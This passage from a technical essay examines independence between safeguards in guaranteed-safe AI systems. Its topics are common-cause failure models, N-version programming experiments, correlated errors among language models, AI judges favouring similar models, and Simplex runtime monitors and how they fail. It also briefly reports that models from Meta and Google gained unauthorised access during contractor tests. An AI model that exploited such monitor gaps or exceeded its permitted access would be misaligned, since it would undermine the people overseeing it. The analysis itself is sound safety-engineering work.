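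A monitor with its own pressure sensor looks more independent than the reviewer because it measures the real reactor, but the world model can still influence the choice of pressure at which it acts. Suppose the model predicts that the pressure would take at least ten minutes to climb from 300 to 400 psi, and engineers therefore set the monitor to open a vent at 300. At the rate the T2 investigators measured for the second reaction, about 32,000 psi per minute, the climb takes about a fifth of a second. The vessel may burst before the vent can relieve the pressure, even though the sensor reads correctly.

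A monitor can also use the model without depending on its accuracy. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. A similar monitor at the reactor could compare the measured temperature with the forecast and stop the batch when the two diverge. An error in the model would then make the monitor more likely to stop the batch, but stopping would help only if the divergence appeared early enough.

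Hidden influence is hardest to notice in a second check trained on the model's outputs. Suppose the verifier is slow, and a developer who wants a fast second opinion trains a neural network on a million simulated batches that the world model has labelled safe or dangerous. The network runs on its own computer and agrees with the world model on 99.9% of new simulated batches, which shows that it copies the world model well. Since the second reaction is not in its training data, the network will probably pass the 205 °C schedule too. In its draft, the FDA asks for test data that are independent of the training data, but testing on fresh batches from the same simulator would not reveal this error.

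Tran and colleagues list six conditions for independent controllers: they must be built independently, receive data from different sources, make their own decisions, take their own actions, operate independently and fail independently. The neural network operates separately, but its developer built it from the world model. The engineer fails the condition on data because everything on her screen comes from the model. The monitor has its own sensor and vent, but its 300 psi figure connects it to the model, a link that someone would find only by asking where the figure came from.

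A simple way to look for such connections is to assume a specific error in the world model and trace its effects through the plant. For example, an analyst could assume that the model omits the second reaction and that the real vessel passes 198.9 °C, then work out what each safeguard would do. A safeguard that would stay idle or act too late gives no protection against that error, even if it handles others well. Tran and colleagues also have a rule that software serving several functions takes the rating of the function in which it has the most control. By the same reasoning, a world model that approves actions and also sets the monitor's threshold needs one rating that covers both uses.

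Until a developer has shown that the safeguards are independent of the model, the prudent value for $I$ is 1. Tran and colleagues likewise start by placing a function in the category of greatest control when they have no other information about it. Weapons engineers do something similar in fault trees, which trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it. Slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, quote a military handbook's instruction to give software errors a probability of one unless analysis supports a lower figure. If $I$ is 1, a reactor with the reviewer, the monitor and the neural network would have an $H$ of 0.1, the same as a reactor with none of them.

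## Independence and shared causes of failure

In the reactor example, the world-model check and the trip each miss one dangerous action in 100. Adding the trip lengthened the calculated average time between burst vessels from 10 years to 1,000. That calculation assumed that the check and the trip fail independently, meaning that learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has.

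Let $A$ be a miss by the world-model check and $B$ a miss by the trip. The probability that both miss the same dangerous action is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that the trip misses an action that the check has already missed. If the failures are independent, this equals the trip's ordinary miss rate, and the joint miss rate is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. If they may not be independent, the two separate miss rates establish only that the joint rate lies somewhere between 0 and 0.01. At 0 the trip stops every action that the check misses, and at 0.01 it stops none of them.

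Dalrymple and colleagues give two examples of their rule for multiplying failure rates. One is a car that detects objects by laser, camera and radar, and the other is a group of AI models that screen inputs for malicious requests. In both cases, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. But heavy snow could blind more than one sensor, and a disguised request could get past several models.

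The saving from testing the parts separately also depends on independence. A developer who runs 300 tests on each of the two parts, instead of 30,000 on the pair, runs 29,400 fewer tests, but can multiply the miss rates only if the parts miss independently.

### Separate teams, code, hardware and data

People often call two safeguards independent because different teams built them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, criticize this loose use of the word and distinguish three kinds of difference: in how two programs are developed, in the programs themselves, and in the situations where they fail. Only the third directly affects the joint miss rate, and developers vary the first two in the hope of producing it.

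Each kind of separation can still leave a shared cause of failure. Separate teams may consult the same textbook and write the same wrong equation into their code. Separate processors protect against a broken chip, but if both run copies of one program, an input that triggers a fault in the program makes both fail. Separate data can share a gap. Two developers could have trained models of the T2 reactor on different halves of its 110 laboratory batches, and neither would have had a measurement above 193 °C.

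Identical copies of a program do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state.

Two functions can fail together even if neither depends on the other. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call two functions of a self-driving car independent if no chain of dependence leads from one to the other. This definition is useful for checking whether a fault in one function can spread to the other. But their example is lane detection and obstacle detection, which are independent in this sense yet use the same sensor inputs, so mud on a shared sensor could make both fail.

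### When a tenth of the misses have a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail for the same reason. The simplest way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for redundant equipment. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from causes that make all the components fail at once, and the rest are independent.

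Suppose the world-model check and the trip each have a miss rate of $m = 0.01$, and that a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, so $\beta = 0.1$. For example, the engineers may have taken both the model's equations and the trip's threshold from the same flawed laboratory report. The shared cause defeats both on a fraction $\beta m = 0.001$ of dangerous actions. Each also misses $(1-\beta)m = 0.009$ for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide by chance on $0.009^2 = 0.000081$. The joint miss rate is therefore

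$$\beta m + \big((1-\beta)m\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

This is about 11 times the 0.0001 it would be if the safeguards failed independently. With ten dangerous proposals a year, as before, the vessel bursts about once every 93 years instead of once every 1,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause ($\beta$) | Joint miss rate | Average time between bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1,000 years |
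| 0.01 | 0.0002 | about 500 years |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | about 93 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 years |

Even if only one miss in 100 has a shared cause, the joint miss rate doubles. Once $\beta$ is 0.1, adding more of the same equipment hardly helps. A third gate with the same miss rate and shared cause would lower the joint rate only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. The shared cause would still contribute 0.001, so the money would be better spent on finding the flawed report.

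The model's weakness is that someone has to supply $\beta$. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but no such records exist for a new world model and its monitor.

### How difficult cases make separate gates fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that one number could capture the dependence between programs, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. Their model explains how programs can fail together even when their developers have only the problem in common.

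Imagine all the teams that might build a gate to a given specification. For each dangerous case $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of the resulting gates that would miss it. An easy case has a low $\theta$ and a difficult one a high $\theta$. Now pick two gates at random. On one particular case, picking a gate that misses it tells you nothing about the other pick, so the probability that both miss is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the cases that arise in use gives

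$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the square of the average miss rate, which is the joint miss rate that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every case is equally difficult. So unless difficulty is constant, the joint miss rate of two randomly chosen gates will on average be higher than independence predicts.

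Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are easy, with a miss rate of 0.001, and 10% are difficult, with a miss rate of 0.091. The average miss rate is $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.091 = 0.01$, as in the reactor example. But the joint miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

or about eight times what independence predicts. Almost all of it comes from the difficult cases. If one gate has missed a case, there is a 91% chance that the case was a difficult one, and this raises the other gate's chance of missing it from 1% to about 8%.

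At a reactor, the difficult cases might be schedules that take the mixture beyond the temperatures anyone has studied. Two teams that never communicate could still both do badly on those schedules.

Shared failures matter even when programs are highly reliable on average. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed that some inputs are harder than others, so the same target takes 17 programs.

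Their result is an average over all the pairs of gates a developer might end up with. Two particular gates may miss entirely different cases and so never fail together. The model gives a reason to expect dependence before anyone has compared the gates, but it doesn't replace the comparison.

### Making teams work differently

Eckhardt and Lee's two gates come from the same population of teams, all free to work as they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate becomes

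$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same cases. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood therefore concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence.

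In the example, suppose that 10% of the cases are also difficult for method B, but none of these are difficult for method A. Each gate still misses 1% of all cases. The joint miss rate falls to about 0.00002, a fifth of the rate expected under independence. If the same cases were difficult for both methods, the joint rate would return to 0.00083. The separate miss rates are the same in both situations, so a developer who knows only those rates can't tell which situation applies.

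Forcing differences also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping software teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the systems engineers, which are an important way to catch errors in the requirements. An error in the requirements can affect every team's software, so isolating teams to prevent shared coding mistakes may leave a worse shared mistake in place.

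### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and UC Irvine write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

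The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Some pairs were far more dependent than the total suggests. One program from Irvine failed 97 times, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs. As a backup for the Irvine program, the Virginia program would have caught only 3 of the 97 failures. A developer who saw only the Virginia program's test results might still have considered it an excellent backup, because it failed on just 0.23% of all inputs.

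The shared faults were mostly subtle. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the second's inputs. The students had made the same mistake about geometry, and neither the wording of the specification nor contact between them explains it.

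Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this application but did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Their later figures show that voting among three versions lowered the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 1. Diversity therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, a worthwhile gain, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

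### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the development process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

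Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They admitted that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the test inputs may have been unusually hard. The six-program experiment had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programmers had less room to differ than those in the Knight and Leveson study, who worked from a purely functional specification. Their main objection was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input.

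One critic, Mark Joseph, also objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted any input on which a majority of the programs failed, but he argued that a system gives a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors at the same time. His objection has some merit for systems that can stop safely when their programs disagree, like the Swedish railway Knight and Leveson describe, which turns its signals red. It makes no difference for two gates that each either pass or block an action. A gate can miss a dangerous action only by passing it, so two gates that miss the same action always make the same error.

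The available evidence was against the critics' view that a stricter process would eliminate common faults, though they might still have been right. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, produced 20 programs at four universities with a method close to UCLA's. Eckhardt and colleagues described the experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and according to the *Reply*, they also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30.

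All these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the factors of 17 and 30 may not apply to a chemical plant. The evidence against assuming independence is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of dependence.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Cost used to be the main obstacle to building many versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A developer could also ask several language models to judge each proposed action. Both approaches give much less protection if the models tend to be wrong about the same things.

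Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

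The 60% is the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could each err on 1% of questions and err together on only 0.01%, as independence predicts, yet still pick the same plausible wrong answer in most of those cases. For two gates, the important number is how often one misses a dangerous action when the other has missed it too, and agreement between wrong answers to exam questions doesn't measure this.

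Kim and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what a gate does, in which one model marked another's answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as the judge and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when AI judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against known answers, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. A gate that used such a judge would be most lenient towards the AI system whose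 errors the judge shares.

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Their measure corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, accounting for the probability each model gives to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means no more agreement than chance. Among 130 models, $\kappa_p$ rose with accuracy, even though every comparison was between models from different developers.

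Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Question difficulty therefore explains little of the trend toward similar errors among more accurate models, even if those models mostly miss the hardest questions. The study does not establish what causes the trend.

Both studies undermine the assumption that choosing the best model from each of two companies will make the models' errors independent. However, their main measurements used multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't give a value of $\beta$ for two current models that review a reactor's cooling schedules.

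### Finding out whether a cause is shared

Models from different developers can fail from a shared cause outside the models. In 2026, tests run by one contractor, Irregular, led to unauthorised access by models that Meta and Google had developed separately. The contractor is an obvious place to look for a link, but its involvement in both cases does not prove that they had the same cause. If one mistake in a test set-up let both models reach systems that should have been closed to them, correcting it would have prevented both incidents, but separate faults would each have needed correcting.

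At the reactor, a developer can measure the dependence directly by testing the trip on dangerous actions that the world-model check has missed. If the trip stops 29 of these in a row, that is evidence that it misses fewer than one in ten of them, and the evidence is about as strong as 300 clean tests provide for a miss rate below one in 100. Because the check misses one dangerous action in 100, finding 29 misses would take about 2,900 dangerous proposals.

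Nobody would run those tests on a real reactor, and a simulation built from the same world model would not reveal the model's errors, because the check's predictions would always match the simulation. The developer needs cases whose outcomes are known from another source, such as small sealed test cells, accident records or a more detailed simulation built by other people. Even these cover only the errors somebody has thought to look for. For the rest, the developer has to argue from how the safeguards work, and a pressure sensor in the vessel supports a better argument than a second forecast of the pressure.

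## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor watches a running system and intervenes when the system is about to break a stated condition. At the reactor, a monitor could read a temperature sensor and start an emergency quench, which floods the vessel with a cold liquid that stops the reaction. Like a trip, it can interrupt a dangerous schedule that passed the world-model check. A quench that starts too late is useless, so the hardest part of the design is deciding when to intervene.

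### The Simplex architecture

Many designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture. Bansal and colleagues credit the idea to one of their own number, the computer scientist Lui Sha, and its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. It has four parts:

- an unverified controller, which normally runs the system and can be anything from a neural network to a human pilot;
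- a monitor, which measures the system's state at short intervals;
- a switching rule, which determines when the unverified controller loses control;
- a verified fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe from a known range of states.

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the unverified controller. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as this controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller. This suits AI systems, which are complex and change often. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

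In a guaranteed-safe design, the AI system and its world-model check together take the place of the unverified controller. The monitor should treat approved and unapproved actions the same way, because its purpose is to guard against wrong approvals. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. A powerful model can propose any action, but it has authority over the physical system only while the monitor's conditions hold.

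### Switching while the fallback can still work

A monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set $C$, which contains every state that satisfies the rule now, from a smaller safe set $S$, which contains the states from which the system can continue to satisfy it.

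The safe set depends on the fallback. Let $\phi(t; x)$ be the state that the system reaches if it starts in state $x$ and the fallback controls it for $t$ seconds. Then

$$S = \{x : \phi(t; x) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

The Simplex architecture maintains the invariant that the system is always in $S$. The unverified controller may act only if the system will still be in $S$ at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and by definition it keeps the system in $S$ from then on. By induction, a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it, whatever the unverified controller does.

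$S$ is easy to work out for a wheeled robot whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the maximum deceleration. A robot moving at 3 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s² needs 2.25 metres to stop. The robot must start braking while the nearest obstacle is still further away than that, with a margin for the distance it travels between checks.

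### The switching temperature at the reactor

Suppose the temperature in the reactor must not exceed 200 °C. It rises by at most 2 °C a second, and a quench takes 10 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor reads the temperature once a second, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 °C in either direction. Engineers can find the switching temperature by following the worst case:

1. The sensor reads just under the switching temperature, so the monitor does nothing. The real temperature may be 3 °C higher.
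2. By the next reading, one second later, the mixture has warmed by another 2 °C. The monitor starts the quench.
3. The mixture warms by a further 20 °C before the quench takes full effect.

The margin has to cover all 25 °C. If $r$ is the maximum rate of heating, $t_q$ the quenching time, $t_s$ the time between readings and $e$ the sensor error, then

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r(t_q + t_s) - e = 200 - 2 \times (10 + 1) - 3 = 175$$

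The monitor must start the quench when the sensor reads 175 °C.

Suppose the AI system proposes the late-cooling schedule with a peak of 205 °C, and the verifier approves it because the world model leaves out the second T2 reaction. The batch heats up as planned until the sensor reads 175 °C, when the monitor quenches it. This omission doesn't affect the quench, because the monitor does not use the world model's forecast.

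The margin can make the monitor unusable for some recipes. T2's intended reaction began at about 177 °C, so this monitor would quench every batch before the reaction started. To raise the switching temperature to 190 °C without changing the limit, the engineers would need a quench that works in 2.5 seconds instead of 10.

### The small world model inside the monitor

The figure of 2 °C a second is a prediction of how the reactor will behave, so it is a small world model and can be wrong. If the mixture could heat up by 3 °C a second, the same monitor might let it reach 211 °C.

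But the bound is much easier to validate than a full model of the reactor, which has to predict the course of every schedule the AI system might propose, including schedules nobody has thought of. The bound is one number that only has to be high enough. Engineers can measure the fastest heating they can provoke with the cooling switched off, then add a margin. They need to do this only for temperatures up to 200 °C, because the quench is supposed to prevent anything hotter. If they are still unsure, they can double the bound to 4 °C a second and switch at 153 °C, which lowers production without reducing safety.

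The measurements still have to represent the plant. A large vessel loses heat more slowly for its volume than a one-litre laboratory vessel, so a bound from the laboratory could be too low. The measurements must also cover every mixture of ingredients that the AI system can choose.

Somebody also has to choose the limit, and 200 °C would have been slightly too high for the T2 recipe. The owners could not have set a limit just below a reaction they didn't know about, but they could have set it at 193 °C, the highest temperature they had tested. With the same bound and quench, the monitor would then switch at 168 °C. A limit like this comes from a record of past tests and doesn't require predicting where the danger begins.

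### Variants and what they assume

The original architecture needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, which can be difficult for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. The monitor always keeps a sequence of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe, such as "start the quench and leave it on". At each step, an unverified planner proposes a new sequence, which begins with the main controller's chosen command and continues with commands meant to return the system to safety. The monitor simulates the new sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and sends its first command. If it is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the old sequence.

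Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both the main controller and the planner are faulty. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so by induction there is always a safe sequence to follow. In one of their examples, 15 simulated F-16s fly across a circle towards each other. Two collide when neural networks steer them directly, but with the monitor all 15 get across and stay 1,500 feet apart.

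The proof assumes that the monitor has an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this overly burdensome, since conventional control theory assumes it too. But it is a serious drawback for a developer who doubts the world model. If the monitor at the reactor simulates each sequence with the same equations as the verifier, it will approve the same 205 °C schedule, a common-cause failure due to the missing reaction. The developer would need a different model for the monitor, or a simple bound like the one on heating.

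Another limitation of the original architecture is that the fallback never gives control back, so a single mistake by the main controller can end the mission. In Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex, the main controller is a neural network, and it regains control when the system is well inside the safe set or when a simulation predicts that the network will not cause another switch soon. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, which are only simulated. The network is trained on the results, with a large penalty for any action that would have taken the system out of the safe set.

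Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. When the fallback replaced a network's action, some networks learned from the replacement, and others learned from their own bad action and a penalty for it. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks trained on the fallback's actions proposed an unrecoverable action every time, while those trained with penalties never did.

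Neural Simplex assumes that the controllers can observe the full state of the system. It also makes an accurate boundary for the monitor's safe set more important. The penalty teaches the network to avoid this boundary, but if the boundary is in the wrong place, avoiding it may not keep the system out of danger.

Switching to a fallback is also a drastic response to a small problem. A quench ruins the batch, even if opening the cooling valve slightly wider would have been enough. A safety filter changes the action as little as it can. If the controller asks for action $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter sends the action $u$ that solves

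$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\| \quad \text{subject to the system staying in the safe set}$$

Suppose the AI system outputs a command to open the valve to 20%, but the valve must be at least 35% open to keep the mixture in the safe set. The filter opens the valve to 35% instead. If the command is 50%, the filter does not change it.

A filter works only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set, and the filter can find that action in time. The filter must also predict how each valve setting would change the temperature. The switching monitor needed to know only the fastest possible heating rate and how long a quench takes, so a developer who chooses a filter to save more batches has to trust a more detailed model.

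### A ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a runtime monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16 fighters have carried since autumn 2014. The pilot is the unverified controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control and performs its fallback maneuver, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

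Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

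The warnings and radio calls depended on the pilot hearing them and reacting, so they all failed when he lost consciousness. Auto GCAS still worked because it needed no response from him. The incident is good evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft from a failed controller in real flight, but it doesn't show how often the system would miss such a dive or interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

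### Experiments with learned controllers

Most of the evidence on neural networks comes from laboratories and simulators. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two physical systems. In each, a neural network and its monitor shared a computer but ran in isolated compartments, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not spread to the monitor.

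One system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor has to balance at the end of a rotating arm. Nesti and colleagues approximated the fallback's safe set with an ellipsoid, the states $x$ for which $x^T P x < 1$, where $x$ contains the two angles and their rates of change and the matrix $P$ determines the ellipsoid's shape. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. The fallback took over when the state left the ellipsoid, and the network regained control once $x^T P x$ fell below 0.1. When a strong push made the network start to lose control of the pole, the fallback took over and steadied it.

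Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this monitor tests only the pendulum's current state. A guarantee requires testing the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the safe set before the next check. Skipping the prediction is like ignoring the time between readings at the reactor and switching at 177 °C instead of 175 °C. They accepted this gap because the timing was tight and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the real safe set, and it never caused a failure in their tests. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5%, they found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the fallback failed, though they note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

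The other system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles ten times a second. As the distance shrank, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover wherever it came too close to the walls, and the rover completed the course. Nesti and colleagues kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. These runs show that the design can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

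Bansal and colleagues measured the negative effects of needless interventions in a driving simulator. They made a neural driving system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each design ten times per scenario. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the neural system alone crashed every time. Adding a monitor with a simpler, verifiable obstacle detector prevented every crash.

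When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car did not need to brake. The neural system alone completed every route, but with the monitor it completed only one in ten, because the monitor could not determine which lane the obstacle was in. Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the neural system's estimate of the lane boundaries, which is the main idea of Synergistic Simplex. This raised completion to seven in ten without causing a collision. In a separate test on another simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle's location to the driving software and let it plan a new route before the monitor applied the brakes. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

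Safety standards usually forbid a monitor from relying on unverified information from the system it guards. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can use the system's lane estimate and still protect against a fault in obstacle detection, provided that neither lane estimation nor obstacle detection depends on the other. The monitor must not use an output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that output could mislead both.

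This guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails too, the lane estimates can mislead the monitor and make a failure more likely than with the original monitor. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is $f_1$ with the original monitor and $f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$ with the monitor that uses lane estimates. If $f_1$ is 0.1, $f_2$ is 0.9 and $f_3$ is 0.5, the probability of failure is 10% with the original monitor, about 51% with the monitor that uses lane estimates, and 91% without any monitor.

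Bansal and colleagues' formula allows the extra risk to be large, although they call it marginal. If $f_3$ is 1, the monitor gives no protection. The protection therefore depends heavily on how often the two faults occur together. In the experiment, both estimates came from the same neural network, so a single fault in the network could plausibly corrupt both.

### Where a monitor cannot bound a controller

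Some systems have no safe state within reach. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle until a person can take over. A fallback may also be too weak to recover the system in time. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) designed fallbacks that had to return a system to its normal range before a deadline. For a simulated pendulum, they found usable fallbacks for deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but with a deadline of 1 second, the fallbacks worked from so few states that they were useless.

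The fallback must also still work after the fault that makes it necessary. At T2 the cooling most likely failed, so a quench using the same water supply might have failed too. If an action does its damage immediately, like firing an explosive bolt, there is no time for a fallback and only a gate can stop it.

Other hazards are impossible to measure while the system is running. Zheng and colleagues list properties that depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information the monitor doesn't have. In a badly stirred reactor, a sensor near the wall could read 170 °C while a pocket in the middle passes 200 °C. The monitor would not intervene, and for this hazard $I$, the share of wrongly approved dangerous actions that end in harm, would still be 1.

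The same problem affects a monitor that relies on a description of the world instead of its own measurements. Zheng and colleagues consider a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions. If the network leaves out a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the list will miss the pedestrian too.

Harm that appears late is also hard for a monitor to prevent. Suppose the temperature sensor sits inside a thick metal sleeve and reports the temperature as it was 20 seconds ago. The mixture could have warmed by another 40 °C since then, so the monitor would have to switch at 135 °C. With a longer delay, it would have to switch below the plant's required operating temperature. If a schedule slowly corrodes the vessel so that it cracks after a year, no temperature reading during the batch will reveal the danger. Engineers would need an early measurement, such as wall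 thickness, and evidence that it predicts the crack.

Finally, the monitor may depend on the same sensor as the controller. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's neural network and monitor in separate compartments, but both used distances from one laser scanner. If the scanner wrongly reported an empty corridor, the network would drive on and the monitor would not stop it. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no sensor fails. At the reactor, the switching calculation allowed for an error of 3 °C, but a sensor stuck at 170 °C could be wrong by any amount. A separate pressure gauge would continue to respond as the reaction ran away. To use it, the engineers would have to calculate a switching pressure, which would require a bound on how fast the pressure can rise.

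## Human review as an independent check

A person can notice hazards that no instrument at the plant measures. An engineer may know that the stirrer has sounded wrong all week, or that the latest sodium came from a new supplier. This makes her approval a natural candidate for a second gate after the world-model check. It lowers $I$, the share of wrongly approved dangerous actions that end in harm, only if she refuses when the model is wrong. Evidence from radiologists, programmers and pilots suggests that people in her position often go along with the error.

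### What a reviewer needs

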